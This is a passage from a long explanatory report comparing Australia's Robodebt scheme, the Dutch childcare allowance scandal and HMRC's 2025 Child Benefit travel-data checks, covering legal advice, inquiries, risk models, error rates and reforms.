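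The Ombudsman's published report did not say whether averaging was lawful, and officials soon used it to defend the scheme. In late September 2017, the acting secretary of Human Services signed a brief for the incoming secretary, Renee Leon. It said the Ombudsman had found that the system could calculate debts accurately, "providing reassurance" that the calculations were consistent with the old manual process. The passage omitted the Ombudsman's finding that the department could not say how many debts were too high. In March 2018, when Leon asked about a debt that the tribunal had rejected, the department's lawyers pointed out that the Ombudsman had not found averaging improper or unlawful.

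### The tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, decided that averaging could not establish that a person owed a debt or how large it was. He reasoned that an average might raise enough doubt about past payments to justify an investigation, but was too uncertain to prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. He also held that the department had to prove the debt, rather than the recipient having to disprove it.

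A department lawyer reviewed the decision and recommended on 24 March that the department accept it. He recorded on the form that the case involved no error of law and no important legal or policy principle. The department would therefore recalculate one person's debt and keep using averaging for everyone else. An appeal would have put the question to the tribunal's second tier. In May, an internal summary predicted that the second tier "would not decide differently", so the department's legal staff apparently expected to lose.

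The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions like these, which made it hard for other people with averaged debts to learn that the same argument had succeeded. Officials inside the department did report some of the decisions to their superiors. In late March, Elizabeth Bundy, the national manager for appeals, told Golightly about another case in which the tribunal had rejected an averaged debt. A colleague warned that failing to have the legal branch contest the decision would "open up Pandora's box". By 19 April, Bundy's team had a list of ten decisions that set aside debts from the online system. She wrote to the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, and others that if the department was not appealing, it was accepting that the tribunal was correct. She noted that in some cases the person might simply have produced new evidence, but that if officials had done something wrong, the department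 needed to address it.

Musolino heard the legal argument again in July, when the barrister Peter Hanks gave the main lecture at a conference on administrative law. Nine Human Services officials had registered, and one of them emailed her a running summary. Hanks argued that raising debts by averaging was inconsistent with social security law and that someone should test the matter in the Federal Court. He also criticised the Ombudsman for not questioning whether the process was lawful. That evening, Musolino sent a summary to the secretary's office, adding that none of the criticisms were new. Campbell wrote "Noted" on a printed copy. Musolino did not specifically ask her staff to investigate Hanks's arguments, and said she relied on the senior lawyers responsible for the subject to advise her if they thought it necessary.

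In September 2017, Carney rejected another averaged debt, which staff had calculated by hand in 2015. When the department recalculated the debt, it fell from $9,342 to $551.19. Leon heard about the case only in February 2018, after the debtor had claimed compensation and said a television programme was interested in his story. She wrote on the brief, "Did we make an error?"

Musolino replied that the department had not made an error, because it had based its decision on the information it had at the time. Musolino called averaging "defensible and reasonable", although people could easily overturn an averaged debt with evidence from an employer or a bank. The first demand had been 17 times the corrected amount. Under this definition, an averaged debt would hardly ever count as an error, however inaccurate it was, unless the person had supplied better information. The department's error count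 would therefore have been close to zero.

After Carney published an article on the subject in April 2018, Leon asked Musolino whether they were confident in the scheme's legal basis. Leon recalled Musolino saying yes, on the grounds that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. The royal commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the legal case. Musolino told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had believed her advice was correct and had no interest in misrepresenting anything to Leon. Leon said she first became aware in April 2018 that the scheme might be unlawful. The commission doubted this, because a month earlier she had received a copy of Carney's September decision.

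The Solicitor-General's opinion, which finally ended the practice, came two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

### Why two inquiries reached different findings

In July 2023, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The law allowed such referrals if the royal commission had information that might raise a corruption issue. Many of the royal commission's criticisms of Robodebt concerned bad administration.

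The National Anti-Corruption Commission had the narrower task of deciding whether each person's actions met the legal definition of corrupt conduct, which includes performing official duties dishonestly and breaching public trust. Incompetence alone does not meet that definition, even if it does great harm. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, but Australian law expects stronger evidence for more serious allegations.

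The commission at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and in 2025 a deputy commissioner took over the case. She heard evidence in private from the six and 33 other witnesses and published her findings in March 2026.

| Person and role at the time | Royal commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
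|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the plan used averaging and did nothing to ensure that cabinet was properly informed | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman or attempting to |
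| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly refrained from giving legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading a cabinet committee, stopped work on a request for legal advice, and told PwC not to provide its report | No corrupt conduct |
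| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Understood that the plan used averaging, and may have known that the cabinet proposal was misleading or avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Wilson and Halbert both worked on the misleading reply of 1 March 2017, and their cases show how much depended on what each person knew. Halbert had not been involved with the scheme between February 2015 and late 2016, and she based her account on colleagues' recollections and incomplete records. She told her staff that the explanation was true and offered to discuss it with the Ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that she and her staff may have written it honestly.

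Wilson had taken part in the 2015 discussions. She denied intending to mislead, saying that she had no reason to and might not have read the reply closely. Her lawyers argued that someone planning a cover-up would be unlikely to start by asking for legal advice. The commission was not persuaded. It noted that she had taken almost three hours to respond to the draft, and inferred that she feared being blamed for letting her department accept an unlawful scheme. Nobody recorded why the 2014 advice was removed from the first reply, so the finding about her motive rests on circumstantial evidence.

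Withnell admitted in the private hearings that he had written the changes that made it look as if the plan involved no averaging, and that he had always known it did. The commission was not satisfied that he had intended to mislead cabinet, because colleagues might have persuaded him by then that the plan needed no new legislation.

The commission did not refer him or Wilson to prosecutors. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and cannot use the evidence they gave against themselves in the commission's hearings. Without that evidence, the commission did not think the case against either of them was strong enough.

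Morrison said he had relied on the cabinet process and his department's advice. The plan was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and the paperwork did not say that it required a change in the law. The commission accepted his account and blamed the two departments for not telling ministers.

The Australian Public Service Commission examined whether officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. It found that 12 current and former officials had done so 97 times in total, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and Leon 13. Campbell's included failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice about the scheme, and creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems. These findings do not contradict the decision to clear Campbell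 of corruption, because an official can breach the code in these ways without being corrupt.

The two findings of corruption were that Withnell concealed the use of averaging and that Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the legal objections to it. Neither finding was about hiding an error rate.

### Which reforms are in force

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would have changed how officials dealt with outsiders. In February 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission how much progress the government had made on three groups of these recommendations.

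The changes to Ombudsman investigations are in place. Agency heads and their staff now have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman has a stronger power to obtain information and keeps a log of communications with the agency. Departments' legal divisions must also oversee replies to investigations like the one in 2017, when lawyers said the request covered the 2014 advice but left the decision to officials. These rules would have made it harder for Social Services to send a partial answer, but they would not have stopped the Ombudsman's office from removing its own appendix.

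The government has also implemented five recommendations about budget proposals. Departments must say whether a proposal requires a change in the law and attach any legal advice on that question. For measures meant to recover overpayments, they must document their assumptions and data sources. The February update did not cover the related recommendation that they give this documentation to the Department of Finance, so its status is unclear.

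Thirteen recommendations concern government lawyers. Two of them are meant to stop agencies from leaving legal advice in draft by requiring them, within three months, to have it finalised or record why they do not need a final version. By February 2026 the government had implemented most of the 13 and was still working on a few, but it did not specify which in its update. The rules on draft advice cover only legal advice, so they would not have applied to PwC's report. The royal commission separately recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, which might have produced a record of why PwC stopped.

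The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that both departments have a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions with important legal or policy implications. The February update did not cover these recommendations either.

The royal commission's proposal that comes closest to addressing the missing error rates is also one of its weakest, because it asks the government only to "consider" setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The update did not mention this proposal, and it is unclear whether any such body is operating in late 2026. The body's proposed remit covers technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. An auditor with those powers could check a random sample of decisions against the facts,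 but none of the 57 recommendations requires anyone to do so.

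## Why did the Dutch government take so long to see that it was punishing innocent parents?

Unlike Australian officials, who had no estimate of how many of the debts they issued were wrong, senior officials at the Dutch tax authority assumed that one in five of the parents hit by their campaign against childcare fraud would be innocent. They had no data to support that figure.

Two inquiries by the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) have examined the campaign. The first questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about what they had known, and published its findings in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The second studied thirty years of fraud policy to find out why the campaign had happened, and published its full report as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

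### An allowance that parents could easily get wrong

Since 2005, the Dutch government has paid parents a childcare allowance that covers part of their costs. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the policy. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration, part of the Ministry of Finance, pays the allowance and recovers overpayments.

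The department pays in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and hours of childcare, and settles the account after the year ends. Maaike van Tuyll, a childcare director at Social Affairs, told the 2020 inquiry that a parent whose estimate of childcare hours was off by half an hour a day could end the year owing €1,200. The allowance is larger for parents with lower incomes, so the poorest had the most to repay.

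In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had to work like a machine because it would handle so many payments.

### Three practices that made small errors ruinous

The "all or nothing" rule came from the department, not parliament. In 2009, the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero if a parent had not paid the personal contribution. He replied that it should judge each case individually and could reduce the allowance instead, but that the strict reading, under which the parent got nothing, was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading and later applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

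Suppose a parent received €9,000 and paid only €600 of a €1,000 contribution. If the department had reclaimed only the shortfall, the parent would have owed €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the full €9,000, even though the money had already gone to the childminder. At a hearing in 2020, an MP said that parents sometimes had to repay up to 25 times their contribution, and a former director-general at Social Affairs agreed that this had been the policy.

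The harm was hard to see in the department's own records partly because the Council of State upheld the rule until October 2019. If a parent was €400 short, a demand for €9,000 was correct on paper, so the case did not count as a false positive. An auditor who compared decisions with the rules would have approved the demand.

The second practice was the "80/20" group approach. In 2013, a television programme revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim Dutch benefits. In response, the Tax and Customs Administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organised fraud. If the team suspected a childcare centre or childminding agency, the Benefits department could stop the allowances of all its clients and require each of them to prove their entitlement with many documents. The department had also decided not to send reminders.

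In February 2014, Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the Tax and Customs Administration, described the clients in such cases as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He told the inquiry he had meant this as a warning that innocent people would suffer. The director-general, Peter Veld, accepted the approach anyway. The managers decided to tell politicians about the 80/20 assumption, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. It is unclear whether they ever told anyone.

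The 20% was in effect a guess at the false discovery rate, but no single figure could have been right for every case. Officials selected agencies rather than individual parents, so if they were wrong about an agency, they had little reason to suspect its clients. In the case known as CAF 11, for example, the department decided on 10 April 2014 to stop the allowances of about 302 parents who used an agency called Dadim. Officials inspected the agency more than a month later, consulted fraud investigators and prosecutors, and concluded there was no evidence of fraud there. The department still treated the parents as potential fraudsters until June 2019.

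The third practice was to refuse a personal payment plan to parents whose debt the authority thought probably resulted from malice or gross negligence. Someone who owed money could normally ask for a plan based on what they could afford, and usually did not have to make further payments after two years. Parents who were refused a plan had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and could lose a car or a home if they fell behind. Some could not get debt counselling either.

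Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped. For twelve days in February 2016, staff had instructions to clear a backlog by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance. According to the Tweede Kamer, staff labelled 920 people this way without individual assessment.

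In 2020, the government reported that a random check had found 94% of the labels unjustified by present-day criteria. A label failed the check if there was no clear evidence of malice or gross negligence, or if officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parent what they were, so some of the people whose labels failed may still have been dishonest. But if the sample was representative, the authority had imposed its harshest repayment terms on at least 23,000 people without proper justification.

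### What the risk model did and what officials decided

The first inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so the main evidence on the department's algorithm comes from the Dutch data protection authority and the second inquiry. From 2013 to 2019, the department used a risk classification model to score applications for allowances. The consulting firm Deloitte helped develop the model, and the department rushed it into use over a long weekend in April 2013, days after the programme about the Bulgarian gang. Experienced staff suggested the risk indicators, but nobody tested beforehand whether the indicators were valid.

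The department's computer system automatically turned most draft awards into formal decisions, but the applications that the model scored as highest risk went to staff. They held back the advance, asked for more documents and decided whether the parent was entitled. Officials chose how much proof to demand, what to do about a missing document and whether to call a parent malicious. The CAF team did not use the model to choose its cases, although it did use the scores to supplement tips it had already received. A perfectly accurate model would therefore not have prevented most of the harm.

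The model did affect who had to face these officials. The data protection authority found that the department had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Parents do not have to be Dutch to receive the allowance, and the authority called the practice discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

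According to the department's own figures, 82% of the parents it ranked highest for checks had a family income below €20,000 and 87% were single, compared with 7% and 14% of the others. The government attributed the difference partly to people with low incomes receiving the largest allowances, but did not rule out bias.

It is probably too late to find out how accurate the model was. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the House received training data only for 2014 and 2019 and did not get the results of the model's runs. Deloitte had warned in 2016 that the department was not retraining the model regularly and did not understand the risk scores well. The model also could not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. Yet in 2015 the Netherlands Court of Audit had presented it as a good example of how to tackle benefit fraud.

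### How enforcement had to pay for itself

In the summer of 2013, officials drew up a "business case" for stricter checks on allowances. The Benefits department would get €25 million a year, and the Ministry of the Interior another €8 million, mainly for the population register. Half of the €33 million came from the childcare budget at Social Affairs and half from the Interior's housing benefit budget. Both ministries expected to save at least as much as they put in, because the department would pay out less in allowances. The department hired about 100 people, set up four new teams to check high-risk applications, and reported the results to the ministries.

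An invented application for €8,000 shows what these results measured.

| What happens | Counts towards the target |
|---|---|
| Staff approve an entitled parent | €0 |
| Staff reject a parent who is not entitled | €8,000 |
| Staff reject an entitled parent who cannot find a document | €8,000 |
| Staff reject an entitled parent, who wins an objection the next year | €8,000 now, with the reversal a year later |

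Wrongly rejecting a claim added as much to the results as rightly rejecting one, while confirming that a payment was correct added nothing, however much work it took. A careful count of errors could only have made the results look worse, as with Robodebt's savings estimates.

Officials called the plan the "fraud business case" and its progress report the "fraud monitor". But Monique van de Bospoort, a member of the department's management team, testified that the new teams found hardly any fraud and mostly turned down incorrect applications. The Tweede Kamer thought the name could have given the false impression that the department was saving €25 million a year by fighting fraud, and that benefit fraud came to at least that much. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of Benefits until 2018, conceded that the name was a poor choice, since the savings came from regular work on incorrect applications.

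An earlier savings target had just as weak a basis. The coalition government formed in 2010 planned to save €180 million through tougher action on benefit fraud. Government forecasters had calculated this sum by multiplying about 56,000 recorded cases of fraud and rule-breaking by €3,200, the average benefit for three months. The Tax and Customs Administration estimated that €10 million a year could be saved on childcare allowance. Reaching the €180 million required €25 million from the allowance, so Social Affairs raised the figure under pressure from the Ministry of Finance and the prime minister's ministry.

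The effect of the business case was clearest in 2018. By September, the department looked likely to miss its €25 million target, and its managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on people who received more than €20,000 a year in allowances. Those people had low incomes. Van de Bospoort explained that every group contains some unjustified applications, and in this group each one was worth more. Managers moved staff from handling objections to carry out half of the checks. In December, the new director, Agaath Cleyndert, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay also pushed the cost of reversing wrong decisions into the following year.

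The managers did not like the business case either. They wanted to ask the two ministries to end it, but expected an easier conversation if they had met that year's target. By then the department had found another flaw in the measure: doing more to prevent incorrect applications made its savings appear smaller.

### Warnings that never became a proposal

Ministers heard about the large repayments early on. In August 2013, officials at Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, of a strong feeling internally that reclaiming everything from people who had acted out of ignorance was a very harsh penalty. Asscher stressed the need to inform parents better. Over the following months, he received letters from or on behalf of parents facing demands for about €8,000 to more than €30,000. He replied sympathetically, but said he could not intervene in individual cases.

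Asscher told the 2020 inquiry that he had relied on the Council of State, which had ruled in the tax authority's favour. He had also assumed that most large repayments came from wrong estimates by parents who had broken no rules, and was working on a new system that would pay childcare providers directly. He did not know how many parents the all-or-nothing rule had affected. In September 2016, it emerged that 20,000 parents had repayment debts they could not pay off in the normal way, but that figure covered debts of every kind and did not show how many were unjust or disproportionate.

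The government came closest to changing the rule in late 2014, when the Tax and Customs Administration proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, except in cases of fraud. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, had already asked why parents had to repay the whole amount. He agreed to phone Asscher if Social Affairs resisted. In January 2015, Social Affairs officials said they did not want to change the law. Nobody told Wiebes, so he never called, and nobody gave Asscher the proposal. That July, officials told Asscher that the matter was no longer a priority for Wiebes. The inquiry could not find out where they had got this idea.

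Wiebes had doubts again in January 2016 and asked to meet the officials dealing with a childcare organisation called De Parel. He recalled "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents, and left convinced that they were malicious. According to the presentations he probably saw, 87% of the De Parel parents had no entitlement to the allowance after the department had considered objections. The figure seemed to confirm the officials' view, but it could not show how many parents had acted dishonestly, because under the all-or-nothing rule even a parent who had paid most of the contribution had no entitlement.

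The National Ombudsman carried out the first thorough outside review. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the CAF 11 case, had approached him before March 2016, but he twice referred her to the tax authority's complaints department. He began an investigation in November 2016 and published his report in August 2017. He found that the tax authority had treated the families unfairly and dealt with their objections far too slowly, and he recommended apologies and compensation.

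The department apologised only to parents it later found to be entitled, and left them to apply for damages themselves. Less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called this answer "idiotic". His successor, Menno Snel, took office in October 2017 and accepted his officials' advice that CAF 11 was an isolated case. The Ombudsman had examined only one group of families, so his report could not disprove this.

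### The memo that nobody filed

The Benefits department had received similar advice from one of its own experts five months before the Ombudsman's report. In late 2016, a member of the management team asked Sandra Palmen, the department's new technical coordinator, to examine the CAF 11 file. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled against the department in one of the parents' cases, and Palmen put her advice in writing within days. She wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly. It had stopped payments to 300 people for an invalid reason, without any work instructions, and had ignored objections for two years. She recommended compensating the parents and reviewing the department's processes.

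PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the Ministry of Finance commissioned from the firm's Dutch branch, traces what happened next. Palmen sent the memo to one member of the management team on 13 March. A second member called it important but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against the appeal the department had just lost. The new version said only that the department could or should have made a different choice. By the next day, the director and the whole management team had the memo, and they discussed it at an away day.

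The managers decided to improve their procedures and hold talks with González Pérez. But the department still required evidence from parents before compensating them, the same demand that had caused many of the problems. A working group also opposed Palmen's idea of a settlement, arguing that parents would lose their right to appeal. González Pérez wanted one sum for all her clients, and she broke off the talks in June. Palmen told the inquiry that the department went against her advice by insisting on looking at each case individually.

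The memo was not archived because the managers had discussed it at an away day instead of a regular meeting, and none of them sent it to the team's secretary. It also had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, which made it harder to find later.

| Who was looking | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | November 2016 to August 2017 | He apparently never saw the memo, since PwC found no sign that it left the department before June 2019 |
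| The tax authority's IT auditors | Autumn 2018 | They searched the names of files and folders, not their contents, and did not find it |
| The broadcaster RTL Nieuws, through a freedom of information request | July to November 2019 | The ministry did not include it; the request concerned documents for political leaders |
| Central Government Audit Service | March 2020 | It learned of the memo two days before publishing its report, and left it out because it added nothing new on the question under investigation |
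| First parliamentary inquiry | August to October 2020 | An official did not pass it on because it had not reached the deputy director-general or anyone higher |

The inquiry wanted to find out what the leadership had known, so it requested only documents that had reached senior officials. This perversely excluded a warning that middle managers had kept to themselves.

The ministry had several copies of the memo by then. On 4 June 2019, a review by a team leader in the department convinced Snel that the CAF 11 investigation had been unsound, and he asked whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier. Palmen sent her memo to a colleague, who forwarded it to three others. The following day, one employee asked another not to circulate it further or save it in the ministry's document system. The employee later said this was to avoid contaminating a reconstruction of who had received it. Officials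 mentioned the memo in a draft factsheet. They replaced the draft two days later but also archived it. MPs found the reference there and asked for the memo, and the inquiry received it on 28 October 2020.

By the middle of that month, 24 employees had received it by email. PwC found no evidence that the two most senior officials, the minister of finance or Snel were among them. Its evidence was incomplete, because one member of the 2017 management team refused to be interviewed and Snel did not let the investigators examine his private phone.

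Officials told PwC that the memo had not seemed important in June 2019, because the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report had already covered its contents. Those two documents had covered most of the facts, but the memo also showed that the department's managers had known in March 2017 that their own expert considered the treatment of these parents wrong. If Snel had known this when he took office, he would have had a better reason to question the advice that the problem was over.

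### What the inquiries blamed and what has changed

The 2020 inquiry found that information management was substandard in every ministry it examined. It also found that officials had provided information to achieve a particular legal or political outcome, so parliament received late, incomplete or wrong answers. Regular progress reports focused on large numbers and targets instead of what was happening to parents. Two former state secretaries described a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that stopped information from reaching them. The inquiry itself also received information late. The day after the inquiry's last hearing, the ministry sent parliament the 2016 proposal to label parents automatically.

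Better filing would have helped ministers see the warnings sooner, but they still would not have known how many parents the department had wrongly pursued, because there is no sign that anyone had counted. Money helps to explain why the department had little reason to count them. The official English summary of the second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes that the proceeds "provided an incentive to look for more fraud, even where none existed".

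The government reversed course in 2019, largely under outside pressure. Questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and at RTL Nieuws had led to the June review of CAF 11. In October, the Council of State abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing rule. In November, an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, found that the department had shown institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. By Christmas Eve, 280 of the 287 parents in that case had received compensation.

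The practices that did the most damage ended years ago. The department stopped shutting off payments to whole groups in this way in 2016. In late 2019 it stopped using the malice label to refuse payment plans, and since 25 December 2019 it has based the allowance on the childcare costs parents actually paid. It also gave up the risk model and the business case in 2019. In 2020 it began more generally to give parents a second chance to send in missing documents, which the Ombudsman had told it in 2017 it was legally required to do.

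In February 2024, however, the second inquiry warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that a similar scandal could happen again. The Dutch House of Representatives' summary of the inquiry's recommendations includes safeguards for the use of data, a larger budget for the data protection authority and the abolition of the whole benefits system. It does not include regular checks on a random sample of decisions, like the check that revealed the problem with the malice labels.

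## How could a successful pilot lead the UK tax authority to stop payments to thousands of eligible families?

Unlike the Dutch managers, who guessed their 20% figure, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) had real data before it expanded its Child Benefit checks. In 2024 it piloted the checks on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, stopped payments to 3,656 families, and later accepted that 1,411 of them (39%) were eligible. If HMRC had repeated the pilot exactly in its 2025 rollout, the same rate across 23,794 enquiries would have meant stopping payments to about 9,200 eligible families. HMRC departed from the pilot's procedure and stopped payments to about 14,000 eligible families.

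### What the travel data could show

The UK does not collect border control data when people leave. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office relied mainly on the details airlines and other carriers must submit before a journey, so cancelled trips showed up as departures. Data on people entering the country exist, but not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

For the pilot, the Home Office searched airline data for claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The search could wrongly flag people who had come home by ferry. It could also flag people who had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, because nobody checks passports at the Irish land border. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to someone else. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

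HMRC's main safeguard was to check payroll records in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. Experienced staff looked for signs that the claimant had kept a UK job during or after the apparent absence. This took judgement because a payment might be an occupational pension, and a company director can stay on a UK payroll while living abroad. The check could not help self-employed people or parents without a job.

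In the pilot, the payroll check removed 527 people before HMRC contacted them. They were just over a quarter of the 1,938 people whom HMRC either removed this way or later confirmed as eligible. The other 1,411 lost their payments until they proved that they lived in the UK.

### Why the pilot passed as a success

The Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC the power to use the data, required a pilot to find out whether they helped to identify and tackle fraud. HMRC also wanted to learn how claimants experienced the process. But the National Audit Office lists four kinds of performance data that HMRC monitored, and none of them concerns claimants' experience:

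- the number of claimants whose details came back from the Home Office
- the number identified as suspected fraud
- the losses prevented
- confirmed fraudulent cases as a percentage of cases opened

None of these includes the number of eligible families whose payments HMRC had stopped. Anyone could have estimated that number by subtracting the confirmed cases from the total, but HMRC had not set out to monitor it.

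The pilot did well on the measures HMRC used. HMRC found that 61% of the cases it opened were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries and around 40% in its former checks on tax credits. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, and forecast a return of £14 for every £1 spent over five years. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3.

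The National Audit Office later recalculated the results for all 4,183 matches that HMRC had investigated, including those the payroll check had removed. It found that 54% were ineligible and 46% were either eligible or removed by the check. The 46% better indicates how often the travel data were misleading, while the 39% applies to the families who lost money.

Whether 61% is a good result depends on what an agency does with a flag. It is a strong result for deciding which families to write to. But HMRC also took it as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately, even though four out of ten suspensions would stop payments to an eligible family. Writing first would have delayed each correct suspension by about a month, costing roughly £117 for a family with one child at 2026-27 rates.

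The pilot also showed that the travel data was less accurate for Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the data flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left. The other 101 flags were wrong, compared with about 59 that would have been wrong at the whole pilot's error rate.

Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, suggested to the Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that oversees HMRC, that the pilot might have included too few cases from Northern Ireland for the problem to show (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The cases were few, but chance could hardly explain so large a gap. Officials would have seen it if they had broken down the results by region. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants turned out to be eligible.

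HMRC's written assessment of the data protection risks was also too optimistic. Officials recognised that the travel data could wrongly flag families, but called the risk "remote" and "tolerable" and the severity of the harm "minimal", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. They expected appeals to correct mistakes. Even if they wrote the assessment before the pilot, the pilot gave them good reason to revise it before the rollout.

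### What changed before the rollout

In May 2025, operations, policy and analytical staff decided at a workshop to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and thought the check was too complicated for them to carry out at the start. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that the aim had been to streamline the operation. HMRC told the auditors that staffing was the main reason.

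The check had kept people with a UK job from losing their payments when it came at the start of the process, but at the end it could only help to get those payments restored.

The workshop also approved the longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to decide claims under the Withdrawal Agreement, the Brexit treaty that lets some people living in Europe keep their entitlement. But it sent all 73 questions to everyone who had travelled there, whatever their nationality, without testing the form first.

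The other change was that the Home Office data now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. It said it had missed the change because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period increased the risk of flagging families over a trip made before their child was born.

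HMRC's internal auditors later found that the project had no senior responsible owner, the official who would normally answer for it, and no forum to approve the move from pilot to routine work. Staff had made the key decisions without enough scrutiny or a formal risk assessment. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff had felt empowered to make these decisions at a working level.

A cross-government board had to approve the wider use of the data, but its job was to review data sharing, not how HMRC treated claimants. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025, changed the process in May and asked for approval in June. It received approval in July without having told the board about the changes. The board therefore relied on results from a process that HMRC had already decided not to repeat. No rule required HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, although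 the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major ones.

HMRC apologised mainly for the missing payroll check. When it ran a simplified version of the check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 families, 38% of those it eventually accepted as eligible. Most of the other 8,800 or so would probably have lost their payments even under the pilot's procedure.

### How HMRC noticed

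HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August 2025. By the week of 8 September it had opened about 2,000, of which 1,755 were still active. It opened 1,438 more the following week and was soon opening over 4,000 a week. It expanded the new process before it knew how most of the first cases would turn out.

According to the data protection assessment, weekly meetings would quickly identify any problems so that HMRC could halt the work if necessary. During the rollout, HMRC counted both eligible and ineligible claims, but it had no direct measure of claimants' experience. It realised around mid-October that it needed to act, as phone calls increased and journalists and MPs began to raise cases. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

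HMRC then corrected its process much faster than the Australian and Dutch agencies had. By mid-November it had finished the payroll check on the open cases and restored payments to the people it cleared. It set up a dedicated telephone team, let people confirm their eligibility by phone, apologised, and gave claimants four more weeks to reply. It also commissioned the internal audit, which reported in December.

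Even so, officials continued to rely on the pilot. In mid-November they told the Cabinet Office that they still expected to find about 64% of cases ineligible, according to an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. In a letter published by the Treasury Committee (2025), Marks said the pilot had found non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of enquiries and prevented about £17 million in incorrect payments. The National Audit Office later put these figures at 61% and about £15 million.

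### Why the published figures disagree

HMRC and ministers published several sets of results over the following months, and the share of eligible families rose and then fell.

| Cases counted | Total | Ineligible | Eligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: enquiries opened | 3,656 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Pilot: all matches investigated | 4,183 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Rollout, end of November 2025, as first reported | 23,794 | 4% | 63% | 33% |
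| Rollout, end of December 2025, as first reported | 23,794 | 5% | 72% | 24% |
| Rollout, end of December 2025, as later corrected | 23,800 | 4% | 54% | 42% |
| Rollout, April 2026, audit office's analysis | 23,794 | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Rollout, 27 July 2026, closed cases only | 23,700 | 39% | 61% | – |

*Child Benefit*, a written parliamentary answer by the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025), gave the first November figures. In January, Marks gave the Treasury Committee the December figures, rounding the eligible share down to 71%.

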